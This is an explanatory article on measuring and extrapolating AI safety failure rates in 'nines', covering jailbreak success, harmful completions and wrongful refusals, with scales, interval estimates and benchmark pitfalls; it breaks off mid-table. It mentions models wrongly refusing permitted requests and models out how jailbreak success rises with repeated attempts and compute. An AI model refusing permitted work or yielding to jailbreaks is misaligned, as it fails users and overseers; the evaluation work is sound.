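# Measuring and extrapolating AI safety failure rates in nines of reliability

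## Failure rates, exposure and nines

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, measure safety partly by counting failures. They run a model on thousands of test prompts, or sample its conversations with the public, and count how often it gives an answer that its rules forbid or refuses one that they allow. Many of the resulting failure rates are small percentages, which are easy to misread. A model that answers harmfully once in 100,000 requests poses very little risk to any one person. But OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and if each made one request a week, that model would give 12,000 harmful answers a week.

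The methods for handling such figures come from reliability engineering, which deals with machines that run a lot and seldom fail, and from the statistics of rare events. People use them to make failure rates comparable across models, estimate them from tests of limited size, and extrapolate them to untested conditions, such as more users, a more persistent attacker, or next year's model.

Most published figures are one of three rates: jailbreak success, harmful completion or wrongful refusal. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its own safety rules. The jailbreak success rate, usually called the attack success rate (ASR), is the share of attacks, or of the harmful goals behind them, that a judge counts as successful. A harmful completion is a response that gives forbidden content, whether or not the user was attacking the model. Its rate in ordinary use measures how often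 the general public gets such responses. A wrongful refusal occurs when the model turns down a request it should have answered, such as a nurse's question about a dangerous dose.

### The unit

Evaluators have to define what counts as a failure before they measure a failure rate, and the judge, who may be a person or another model, has to be able to recognise one. The *exposure* is the number of units of use examined, such as responses, conversations, tasks or users. The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that one unit contains a failure. Dividing the number of units with a failure by the exposure gives an estimate of p, with a wide margin of error if the test was small.

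When p is tiny, its zeros are awkward to read, so operators of computer services count the nines in the success rate instead. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on keeping large services running, gives availability targets of 99.9%, 99.99% and 99.999%. Each further nine cuts the allowed failure rate by a factor of ten. Exposure is traditionally measured in time, so a service with a target of 99.99% may be down for 52.56 minutes a year. Google found this measure of little use for its own services, which run all over the world and are nearly always up somewhere, so it counts requests instead. A system that handles 2.5 million requests a day can return 250 errors and still meet a daily target of 99.99%. The same method works for a language model, with bad responses counted as errors.

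Google's reasoning about how many nines to aim for applies less well to AI safety. The chapter argues against too much reliability because someone with a 99% reliable smartphone cannot tell 99.99% service reliability from 99.999%, and because one more increment may cost 100 times as much as the one before. That makes sense for a page that fails to load, since the user blames the phone and tries again, but much less sense for a harmful answer, which reaches the user intact. Google's engineers also distinguish failures by severity. In a contacts application, a missing profile picture and a stranger seeing someone's private contacts each count as one failed request, but only the privacy leak would justify taking the whole service down. Nines measure how often failures happen, so the definition of a failure has to account for severity.

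The mathematician Terence Tao proposed a wider use for the unit in a blog post, Tao's *Nines of safety* (2021). His complaint about percentages was that whether one is good or bad depends on the setting in a complicated way: a share of the vote that would make a landslide would be a terrifying survival rate for an operation. For the probability of avoiding some very bad outcome he suggested a logarithm. An activity has k nines of safety when its failure rate is 10 to the power of minus k, or

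k = −log₁₀ p.

| Nines (k) | Failure rate (p) | Uses without failure | Expected failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 99% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 99.99% | 100 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 99.999% | 10 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 99.9999% | 1 |
| 7 | 0.0000001 | 99.99999% | 0.1 |

Certain failure is zero nines of safety, and perfect safety is infinitely many. The number can be fractional, and Tao rounds it to the nearest tenth because estimates of small probabilities are rarely accurate enough to justify more precision. A 50% chance of failure, as in a coin toss, is about 0.3 nines. Roman decimation killed one soldier in ten, so each soldier had exactly one nine of safety.

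Engineers use fractional nines more loosely. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, another chapter of the same book, calls 99.95% "three and a half nines" because of its final 5, although the logarithm gives 3.3. Exactly 3.5 nines would be about 99.97%, or roughly three failures in 10,000 instead of five.

Because nines are logarithmic, they measure an improvement by the proportion of failures it removes. Going from 98% to 99% safe halves the failures and adds 0.3 nines, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.01, although both are one percentage point. (The logit, another logarithmic scale, differs noticeably from nines only where failures are common.) Tao would have people ask of any precaution, "How many extra nines of safety does it add?" OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65 to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's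 standards, which is a gain of 0.5 to 0.7 nines. The figure in nines sounds smaller, but it is more informative for anyone whose target is several nines away.

### What counts as one use

A number of nines means little without the exposure it was measured over. A jailbreak rate can be calculated per attempt or per harmful goal. If a goal counts as reached when any one of several attempts succeeds, the rate per goal rises with the number of attempts allowed. The rate of harmful completions in ordinary use can be calculated per response, per conversation, or per user over a week or a month. For wrongful refusals, a developer can divide by all the requests that deserved an answer, or only by a test set of innocent requests that look suspicious, where the rate will normally be far higher.

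Suppose that in one month 10,000 people hold 100,000 conversations with a model and receive a million responses, 100 of them harmful. The failure rate per response is 0.0001, or four nines of reliability. If the 100 harmful responses occurred in 100 different conversations with 100 different people, the failure rate is 0.001 per conversation (three nines) and 0.01 per user (two nines). If they instead occurred in ten conversations with ten different people, ten in each, the rate per response is unchanged, but the rate falls to 0.0001 per conversation (four nines) and 0.001 per user (three nines). If a developer publishes only one of these rates, readers can't work out the others, because the conversion depends on how the failures cluster.

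OpenAI, writing about context in sensitive conversations, notes that signs of risk can be spread across several messages. A judge who sees each response alone may pass every one and miss a failure that is clear from the whole conversation. This is a reason to use the conversation as the unit, at least for harms of this kind.

Counting only difficult cases as exposure changes the result even more. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that in OpenAI's tests from the same round of work, the share of responses to prompts about suicide that followed the company's rules rose from 77% to 91%. That leaves a failure rate of 9%, or one nine. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.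 If each of those users received one relevant response, and the model failed on 9% of them, the failure rate over all weekly users would be 0.0135%, or 3.9 nines. This second figure is only an illustration, since test prompts may be harder or easier than real conversations and a person in distress rarely sends just one message. Still, a company could truthfully describe the same behaviour as one nine or as nearly four. The first figure is the one that matters to the users in that 0.15%, who numbered about 1.2 million when ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

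In a 2015 column for the computing association USENIX, Dan Geer discussed Jardine's work on the safety of cyberspace, in which raw incident counts made things look worse than counts adjusted for the size of the network. Geer concluded that "the denominator matters" and that bare counts are a poor basis for decisions. That seems right for measuring how well a system works, but the count still measures how much harm reaches people, and it can rise while the rate falls. Weekly users grew from 800 million in late 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026, so the failure rate per user would have had to fall by a third, or 0.2 nines, to keep the weekly number of affected users constant.

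### How small rates add up

The probability that one use passes without a failure is 1 − p. If n uses are independent and each has the same p, the probability that all of them pass is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a model with five nines, p = 0.00001, this gives:

| Uses (n) | Expected failures (np) | Probability of at least one failure |
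|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | Practically 100% |

Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses on average. A busy individual might use a chatbot perhaps a thousand times in a year, and will most likely not see the failure in that time. Over 100,000 uses, the expected number of failures is one, but the chance of seeing none is 37%, because some runs of that length contain two or three. Over ten million uses, the chance of seeing none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

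Tao's shortcut for mental arithmetic is that repeating an activity n times removes about log₁₀ n nines. Starting from five nines, a thousand uses remove three and leave two, which matches the 1.0% in the table. Moving from a daily rate to a yearly one removes 2.6 nines. The shortcut becomes less accurate as the result approaches zero. For 100,000 uses it gives zero nines, while the exact figure is 0.2. For ten million it gives minus two, which Tao says to read as a forecast that failure is very likely. One can also work backwards from a target to the reliability it requires. To have an even chance of getting through 1.2 billion uses without a failure, a model would need about 9.2 nines.

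These calculations assume that failures are independent and that p is constant, and use of a language model can violate both assumptions. Tao warns of a workforce in which trained workers never fail at a task and untrained workers always do. If one worker in ten is untrained, a worker picked at random has one nine of safety. If that worker does the task ten times, the formula gives a 65% chance of at least one failure, but the true chance is still 10%, because the worker either always fails or never does. A model that always mishandles one phrasing and never mishandles any other behaves the same way when someone repeats a prompt. This clustering makes the formula overestimate the chance of at least one failure. The expected number of failures is still np, so the failures that do occur come in batches.

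The formula can underestimate the chance of failure when p changes between uses. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. A p measured on short conversations would then be too low for long ones. If the uses are independent but each has its own rate, the chance of at least one failure is one minus the product of the (1 − p) values. A few uses with high rates can dominate this result, yet an average over many easy cases can hide them. Among 1,000 uses with p = 0.00001, raising a single one to p = 0.01 doubles the chance of a failure, from about 1% to 2%.

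### The comparison with aviation

Commercial aviation shows that people can reach a high number of nines in a dangerous industry. About one flight in 16 million ends in a fatal accident, which Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, rounds to seven nines in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). Barak uses the figure mainly to show how long such a record takes to build. Deaths per trillion passenger-kilometres took 50 years to fall by roughly two orders of magnitude, or about one nine every 25 years, and Barak argues that AI developers do not have 50 years. This rate measures exposure by the distance passengers travel, so the gain per flight may have been somewhat different.

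Barak also considers AI a harder case than aviation because it has no single outcome to track. An airline can record whether an aircraft "landed safely", but a general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can, including direct physical harm, misuse, misinformation and social upheaval. AI failures can also be harder to notice than crashes, since a harmful answer is counted as a failure only if some judge reads it and recognises the harm.

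A developer can respond by listing many kinds of failure and measuring each, roughly as the separate rates for jailbreaks, harmful completions and refusals do. However, the list as a whole guarantees fewer nines than the model achieves on each entry. If the list has 100 entries and the model achieves five nines on every one, the chance that a response contains at least one listed failure could be as high as 100 × 0.00001, or 0.001, which is only three nines. This bound holds whether or not the failures are independent, but it excludes any harm that nobody thought to define.

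Barak nonetheless wants nines as the target. He writes that in high-stakes uses, developers should be able to ensure that an AI complies with its specification, the written rules for its behaviour, "to an arbitrary number of 'nines'", perhaps by devoting resources to safety in proportion to the reliability required. He adds that nobody knows how to do this today. He also wants the compliance to hold when an adversary supplies part of the input, and here the comparison with aviation no longer holds. The aviation rate is an average over actual flights, in whatever weather they meet. People who write jailbreaks search for the inputs on which a model fails, so a model can have five nines over ordinary requests and still fail against most of a skilled attacker's attempts.

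## Percentage, log and logit scales

The same change in a failure rate can look large on one scale and negligible on another, so the choice of scale affects which improvements people notice and what their extrapolations predict. Plain percentages, or failures per million, suit anything that adds up, such as the number of people harmed. Logarithms suit rates that stay small, as harmful completions and wrongful refusals usually do in ordinary use. The logit is normally better for attack success rates, which can fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. But when an attacker makes independent attempts at the same goal, a less familiar transform, the complementary log-log, fits exactly.

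### The transforms

A number of nines is log₁₀ p with the sign reversed. The logit replaces p with the odds, the ratio of failures to non-failures:

logit p = log(p / (1 − p)).

The complementary log-log, or cloglog, takes two logarithms:

cloglog p = log(−log(1 − p)).

Statisticians mostly use natural logarithms for both. The table below uses base 10 so that the values line up with nines, except for the inner logarithm of the cloglog, which is natural. One unit in base 10 is about 2.3 natural units.

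| Rate (p) | log₁₀ p | Logit (base 10) | Cloglog (outer log base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −4.000 | −4.000 | −4.000 |
| 1% | −2.000 | −1.996 | −1.998 |
| 10% | −1.000 | −0.954 | −0.977 |
| 50% | −0.301 | 0 | −0.159 |
| 90% | −0.046 | 0.954 | 0.362 |
| 99% | −0.004 | 1.996 | 0.663 |

The log and the logit differ by −log₁₀(1 − p), which is 0.004 at 1%, 0.05 at 10% and 0.30 at 50%. Below 1%, the difference is too small to matter when choosing a scale for a chart. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses base-10 log odds as its safety scale because they closely match the number of nines. For example, the log odds of a 0.9999 chance of safety are about 4.

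The log and logit scales diverge at rates above 10%. The logarithm of a rate can never exceed zero, so all rates from 50% to 100% lie within about 0.3 units of each other on the log scale, while the logit keeps rising without limit as the rate approaches 100%. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) explains that swapping success and failure only reverses the logit's sign. An attacker counting successes and a defender counting blocked attacks therefore get the same numbers with opposite signs. The cloglog lacks this symmetry, so anyone using it has to decide which outcome to count.

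### Equal steps, unequal consequences

Suppose one developer cuts its rate of harmful completions from 2% to 1% and another cuts its rate from 0.02% to 0.01%. Each has halved its rate and gained 0.3 nines, but over a million conversations the first cut prevents 10,000 failures and the second prevents 100. The log scale, which treats the two cuts as equal, is reasonable for judging how well a training method works, since the method may well halve whatever rate it starts from. It would be a poor guide for a company deciding which of two products to fix first, unless the safer product had a hundred times as many users.

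Attack success raises the opposite problem. When an ASR rises from 90% to 99%, log₁₀ p increases by only 0.04, which is too small to see on most charts. The base-10 logit increases by 1.04, because the share of attacks that fail has dropped from one in ten to one in a hundred. Researchers comparing strong attacks would want to see that difference. But the logit scale can overstate how much a safeguard helps. A safeguard that lowers an ASR from 99% to 90% improves the logit by the same 1.04, yet an attacker who can make a second, independent attempt at each goal is back at 99%.

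### Finding the scale on which an effect is constant

Medical statisticians have a more principled way to choose a scale. A doctor needs one on which a treatment's effect stays the same from patient to patient, so that they can apply a published estimate of that effect to a patient whose risk without treatment they know. Extrapolating a safeguard's effect from one model to another is the same kind of problem.

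Medicine usually uses the risk ratio, which is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it. A constant risk ratio is a constant shift in log p. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, gives two objections to using it everywhere. It can predict risks above 100%, since doubling a 60% risk gives 120%, and its predictions depend on whether one counts deaths or survivors. The biostatistician Mindel Sheps had proposed a solution in 1958, which was to use the risk ratio for treatments that lower a risk and the ratio of the probabilities of escaping the bad outcome for treatments that raise it. Later literature calls the second ratio the survival ratio.

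Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) give a causal argument for this rule in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* Their example is penicillin, which lowers the risk of rheumatic fever after a throat infection but can cause anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. If the drug prevents the fever in a fixed share of patients, whatever their starting risk, it multiplies the risk of fever by a constant. If it triggers anaphylaxis in a fixed share, it multiplies the chance of avoiding it by a constant.

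A safeguard or attack can multiply either the failure rate or the share of cases without a failure by a constant. A filter that catches 90% of harmful answers, whichever model wrote them, cuts a 2% failure rate to 0.2% and a 60% rate to 6%. Both reductions are one nine, but on the base-10 logit scale the first is 1.01 units and the second is 1.37. A new jailbreak that works on 30% of goals, regardless of whether older jailbreaks already worked on them, raises an attack success rate of 1% to 30.7% and one of 50% to 65%. In both cases the share of goals on which every jailbreak fails is multiplied by 0.7 (the survival ratio), but the change differs in nines and in logits.

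The argument depends on strong assumptions, as Huitfeldt and colleagues acknowledge. The treatment must never have the opposite effect on anyone, and whether it works must be unrelated to the patient's starting risk. A filter would violate the second assumption if it mostly caught crude failures that better-trained models no longer make, and its gain in nines would shrink as models improved. None of the four mechanisms that Huitfeldt and colleagues describe produces a constant odds ratio, which is equivalent to a constant shift in logits. The logit's advantages are mathematical, since it keeps every prediction between 0 and 100% and works the same way whether one counts failures or successes.

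### Attack success against compute

Those advantages make the logit useful for plotting attack success against effort. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how the ASR rose as an automated attack received more computing power, and worked out in an appendix what a straight line on such a plot would mean. Let p be the ASR and C the compute that the attacker spends, and suppose that the logit of p is linear in the logarithm of C:

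log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a log₁₀ C + b.

Raising 10 to the power of each side removes the logarithms and leaves the odds:

p / (1 − p) = 10ᵇCᵃ.

Solving for p gives

p = 10ᵇCᵃ / (1 + 10ᵇCᵃ).

While 10ᵇCᵃ is far below 1, the denominator is almost exactly 1 and p ≈ 10ᵇCᵃ. This is a power law: multiplying compute by a fixed factor multiplies the ASR by a fixed factor. At the other end, when 10ᵇCᵃ is large, the share of attacks that fail is

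1 − p = 1 / (1 + 10ᵇCᵃ) ≈ 10⁻ᵇC⁻ᵃ.

So the attack failure rate also follows a power law, with the same exponent a but the opposite sign. The same slope describes how quickly the success rate rises at first and how quickly the failure rate later approaches zero.

With a = 0.5, for instance, every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by ten. An ASR that starts at 1% rises to 9.2%, 50%, 91% and 99% with successive increases. Extending a straight line through only the first two values on a log scale would give 84% for the next step and then 772%.

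Howe and colleagues took these measurements in 2024, mostly on classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, which they built from two families of small open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The ASR rose smoothly with compute in these tests, but the derivation assumes that the line is straight. Howe and colleagues caution that their fits "can be deceiving". On one task, larger Qwen2.5 models appeared by eye to be harder to attack, while the fitted slopes indicated the opposite.

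Predicting from a straight line is also risky near either end. Most of the information about the slope comes from data in the middle, where successes and failures are both common. If, say, 5% of goals were unreachable with any amount of compute, the ASR would level off at 95%, and the line would not show this. Similar caution applies to regressions of the logit of ASR on the capability gap between attacker and target.

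### Repeated attempts

The complementary log-log comes from a specific account of how attacks add up. If attempts at a goal are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the earlier formula for repeated uses gives the ASR@N, the share of goals reached within N attempts:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Moving the 1 across and taking logarithms turns the power into a multiplication:

−log(1 − P) = N × [−log(1 − p)].

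Taking logarithms again turns the multiplication into an addition:

cloglog P = cloglog p + log N.

Making N attempts therefore adds log N to the cloglog, whatever the value of p. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. On the base-10 scale, the cloglog of 1% is −1.998, and adding log₁₀ 90 (1.954) gives −0.044, the cloglog of about 60%.

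*Generalised Linear Models for Dependent Binary Outcomes* (2019), a study of influenza in households, interprets −log(1 − p), with a natural logarithm, as the rate at which a person encounters infection. Someone exposed to a constant rate Λ over one unit of time escapes infection with probability e^(−Λ), so Λ = −log(1 − p), and the cloglog is the logarithm of that rate. The study favors the cloglog over the logit in such cases because its coefficients are easier to interpret: each one corresponds to multiplying the rate by some factor. For a jailbreak, doubling the rate has the same effect as doubling the number of attempts.

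The next table starts all three scales at an ASR of 1% and increases the attacker's effort. For independent attempts, effort is the number of attempts. The other two columns extend straight lines with a slope of 1.

| Effort | Independent attempts (cloglog) | Straight line in logit | Straight line in log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 10% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 50.3% | 100% |
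| 1,000 | 99.996% | 91.0% | 1,000% (impossible) |

A noisy test could hardly distinguish the curve for independent attempts from the logit line up to an effort of 10. At an effort of 1,000, independent attempts leave about four goals in 100,000 unreached, while the logit line leaves nine in 100. The attack failure rate falls exponentially with independent attempts but as a power law on the logit line, so an evaluator who picks the wrong scale can be wrong by a factor of 2,000 about how many goals remain unreached.

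Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not fit attackers who adapt, or requests that differ in difficulty. One of their experiments shows why difficulty matters. They sent 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2, an old open model. One of their judges counted no successes with one response per request, but 25 successful requests with 100 responses each. If all 50 requests were equally difficult, this would imply a success probability of 0.7% per response, and 99.9% of the requests would succeed with 1,000 responses each. But the results are just as compatible with 25 requests that succeed 5% of the time and 25 that never do. In that case, the ASR would stay at about 50% even after another 900 responses per request.

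### Prompts that differ in difficulty

Statisticians deal with this by letting each prompt have its own difficulty. In the simplest version, the logit of the failure rate is a sum of two terms:

logit p = model term + prompt term.

The prompt terms follow a bell curve, and the data determine its width. This is called a *mixed model*, and the prompt term is a *random intercept*. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes the same technique in defence testing, where each day of a trial gets its own term so that testers can generalise beyond the few days they observed. AI evaluators likewise want to generalise to prompts that weren't in the test.

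*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) recommends this approach. In this report from the US standards agency, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks. They distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions that the set could have included. A harmful completion rate can likewise describe one fixed set of prompts or all similar prompts. A claim about all similar prompts needs a wider margin of error, because another set of prompts might have been harder.

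Mixed models also separate two kinds of variation that an average combines: differences in difficulty between questions, and inconsistency across repeated attempts at the same question. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, compares two reasoning tasks on which a group of models scored about 83%. On questions about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent when given the same question repeatedly, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical fallacies, difficulty varied less, and the models were less consistent across attempts at the same question. In a safety test, a model whose failures vary mainly between prompts would resemble Tao's workforce of trained and untrained workers, and retrying one prompt would change little.

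The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built a more elaborate version called *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It arranges results in a hierarchy, such as repeated attempts within questions and questions within subject areas. The estimates at each level draw on data from the other levels, which statisticians call partial pooling, so the estimate for a category with few observations moves towards the average of related categories. This reduces noise when tests are expensive, but it can also make a dangerous category with few observations look safer than it is.

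In one application, the logit of success on a task is the sum of terms for the AI model, the task's labelled difficulty and the individual task, plus a coefficient multiplied by the amount of reasoning the AI model was set to do. A positive coefficient means that more reasoning raises the odds of success by the same factor on every task the coefficient covers. The same equation would work for harmful answers. If a new safeguard had a coefficient of −0.69 in natural logarithms, it would halve the odds of failure on every prompt, because e^(−0.69) is about 0.5. A failure rate of 0.1% would fall to 0.05%, 50% would fall to 33%, and 90% would fall to 82%.

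The effect on the overall odds of failure is usually smaller than the effect on each prompt, which is what the coefficient measures. Suppose half the prompts fail 10% of the time and half fail 90% of the time, for an average of 50%. Halving the odds on every prompt lowers these rates to 5.3% and 81.8%, for an average of 43.5%, so the overall odds fall by only 23%. Finding the rate for a whole population therefore requires calculating p for every prompt and then averaging. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which covers safety benchmarks among others, uses a random intercept for each prompt and reports its effects as odds ratios, so these are also effects on a given prompt.

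The bell curve can also be wrong. On GAIA, a set of 165 practical tasks for AI agents, Luettgau and colleagues found that the AI models either always passed or always failed most tasks. A Beta-Binomial model fitted the results better than an ordinary binomial one. It gives each task its own success rate, and those rates can cluster near 0 and 1. Jailbreak tests may well look similar, with some prompts that work nearly every time and many that never do.

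An overall score depends on how the questions are weighted. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, where it scored 47% and 84%. A plain average over all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them are reasoning questions. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two areas, which Luettgau's team considers the intuitive answer. That is a sensible summary of ability, but neither weighting gives the right failure rate in deployment unless it matches how often people ask each kind of question.

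Both institutions demonstrated their methods on tests of ability, where correct and incorrect answers are both common. If a model avoided harmful completions with four or five nines of reliability, most prompts would show no failures, and the estimates would depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

### The case against log scales

The most basic objection to log scales is that harm is proportional to the number of failures. For the same number of answers, going from 2% to 1% prevents a hundred times as many failures as going from 0.02% to 0.01%, but the two changes look the same on a log axis. This objection is correct, so decisions about where to spend effort should use expected numbers of failures. Log scales are for comparing methods and for extrapolating, and the results can then be converted back. Forecast errors need converting too, because an error of 0.3 nines sounds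 small but means that about twice or half as many people are harmed as predicted.

Another objection is that zero has no logarithm. A model with no failures in 1,000 test prompts would have infinitely many nines, while one with a single failure would have three. Some analysts add a small constant to the count, but the result then depends heavily on the constant. Adding 0.5 failures gives 3.3 nines, and adding 0.001 gives six. It is better to report the count with an upper limit on the failure rate, since a model with no observed failures can still have a rate above zero. Logit models can also use counts of zero directly, because they apply the logarithm to the underlying rate instead of the observed one.

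Nines mislead most when they are averaged. Suppose people use a model equally for two categories of request, and it has two nines in one and six in the other. Its failure rates are 0.01 and 0.000001, which average to 0.0050005, or about one failure in 200 (2.3 nines). Averaging the nines instead gives four, or one failure in 10,000. If the developer raised the safer category from six nines to nine, the average of the nines would rise from 4 to 5.5, but the overall failure rate would barely change. The remedy is to average the failure rates, weighted by share of use, before taking the logarithm. Logits also have to be converted to failure rates before averaging. The term for the AI model in a mixed-effects model describes a prompt of average difficulty on the logit scale, and the failure rate on that prompt can be much lower than the average across prompts.

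Many people also find logarithms hard to read. When someone reposted Tao's *Nines of safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wanted to go further and use logarithmic odds, but conceded that this would be "a harder sell". Another suggestion in the comments was to change the unit, as laboratory scientists do with microns. Failures per million work the same way. A rate of 0.015% becomes 150 per million, which most people can understand and which still adds up correctly. This unit is less convenient for a chart that has to show both 150 per million and 900,000 per million.

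### What to report

For each of the three rates, a report should first give the raw counts of failures and units of use. Readers can use these counts to calculate any transform, pool results from several tests with suitable weights, and see how much evidence there is. They could not do all of this with only a percentage or a number of nines.

Failures per million and nines work well together for reporting harmful completions in ordinary use. A developer might report 37 harmful conversations out of 250,000, which is 148 per million, or 3.8 nines. The breakdown by category should also give counts, so that readers don't average the nines.

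A report of an attack success rate (ASR) should state what it counts and how many attempts were allowed. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) divides the number of rule-breaking responses under attack by the number of responses evaluated, while Nguyen and colleagues count goals, each of which can have several attempts. The MLCommons benchmark also pairs each ASR with a baseline, the rate at which the model breaks its rules on the same requests without the attack. An attack that reaches 46 of 200 goals is more impressive if the unmodified requests reached 2 than if they reached 40. Percentages are fine for a single result. For comparing many attacks or levels of effort, the logit is a better axis, or the cloglog if the attempts are independent repeats.

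Wrongful refusals need two separate rates, one over all ordinary requests that deserved an answer and one over a test set of innocent requests that look suspicious. The first rate may be small enough to report in failures per million and nines. The second may be tens of per cent, so a percentage is clearest, with logits for comparing models or for plotting refusals against missed harmful requests. Pooling the two sets would give a rate that depended mainly on how many suspicious-looking requests the evaluators wrote.

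## How many nines a finite test can support

A model that fails on average once in 2,000 uses has about a 61% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. The number of nines that a test with no failures can support depends on the number of trials, but once failures appear, the precision of the estimate depends on how many there are.

### The rule of three

If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

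(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, log(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A claim of k nines requires a bound of 10⁻ᵏ or lower, so it takes about 3 × 10ᵏ trials without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety benchmarks such as AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

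| Failure rate to rule out | Nines | Clean trials needed | Chance that a model with this rate passes 520 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.001 | 3 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.0001 | 4 | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 0.00001 | 5 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

If a model has no failures on AdvBench, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or 2.2 nines. The 95% means that an evaluator who calculates bounds this way for many models will be right at least 95% of the time. It isn't the probability that this model's failure rate lies below the bound, which would also depend on what the evaluator knew beforehand.

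The bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Without an assumption linking benchmark prompts to real queries, a benchmark run with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in ordinary use.

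Published failure rates of 0% are often hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which audits developers' reports, points out that 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule may not mean zero failures. For example, three failures in 1,000 trials round to 0% to the nearest percent.

### Exact and Bayesian intervals

When a test does find failures, the evaluator needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. The probability of exactly k failures in n independent trials follows the binomial distribution:

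P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval uses this formula directly. Its upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the value at which k or more would. Kaur takes a result from the documentation of Claude 2, an old Anthropic model, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response that the judge considered too harmful. The estimated failure rate is 1.2%, or 1.9 nines, and the exact interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, or from 2.5 nines down to 1.5. With zero failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is about 3.7/n. The rule of three gives a smaller upper limit because it puts the whole 5% on one side.

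A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing what the evaluator believed about p before the test. The usual choice is a Beta(a, b) distribution, which works roughly as if the evaluator had already seen a failures and b successes. After k failures in n trials, the distribution becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with a mean of (a + k)/(a + b + n). Unlike an exact interval, this gives the probability that p lies in a given range, but when k is zero that probability depends heavily on a. The next table shows what four priors imply after 1,000 trials without a failure.

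| Prior | Mean failure rate after the test | 95% upper bound | Bound in nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.100% | 0.30% | 2.5 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.050% | 0.19% | 2.7 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.010% | 0.06% | 3.2 |
| Beta(1, 9,999) | 0.009% | 0.03% | 3.6 |

The first three priors are all meant to express ignorance, but their means differ by a factor of ten. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) compares five priors of this type, including these three, and finds that the choice matters most when the budget is small. The choice matters much less once some failures have been observed. After 20 failures in 100,000 trials, the means under the first and third priors are 21 and 20.1 per 100,000, a difference of 0.02 nines.

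The fourth prior represents someone who already had evidence equivalent to one failure in 10,000 uses. That person's upper bound was 3.5 nines before the test and is 3.6 after it, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. Kaur makes a similar point with two hypotheses. If an evaluator thinks failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% are equally likely, 520 clean trials lower the probability of the worse rate from 50% to only about 43%.

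### Precision comes from failures

The number of failures in a long test varies from one repetition to the next with a standard deviation of about √k, where k is the number expected. The relative error in the estimated rate is therefore √k/k, or 1/√k. A small relative change in p is the same size as the change in its natural logarithm, and dividing by log 10 (2.303) converts it to nines:

standard error of log₁₀ p ≈ 0.43/√k.

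The number of trials doesn't appear in this formula, so ten failures in 1,000 trials and ten in a million give equally precise estimates in nines. The table shows results for tests of 100,000 independent trials.

| Failures | Estimate in nines | Standard error | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.43 | 4.3 to 6.6 |
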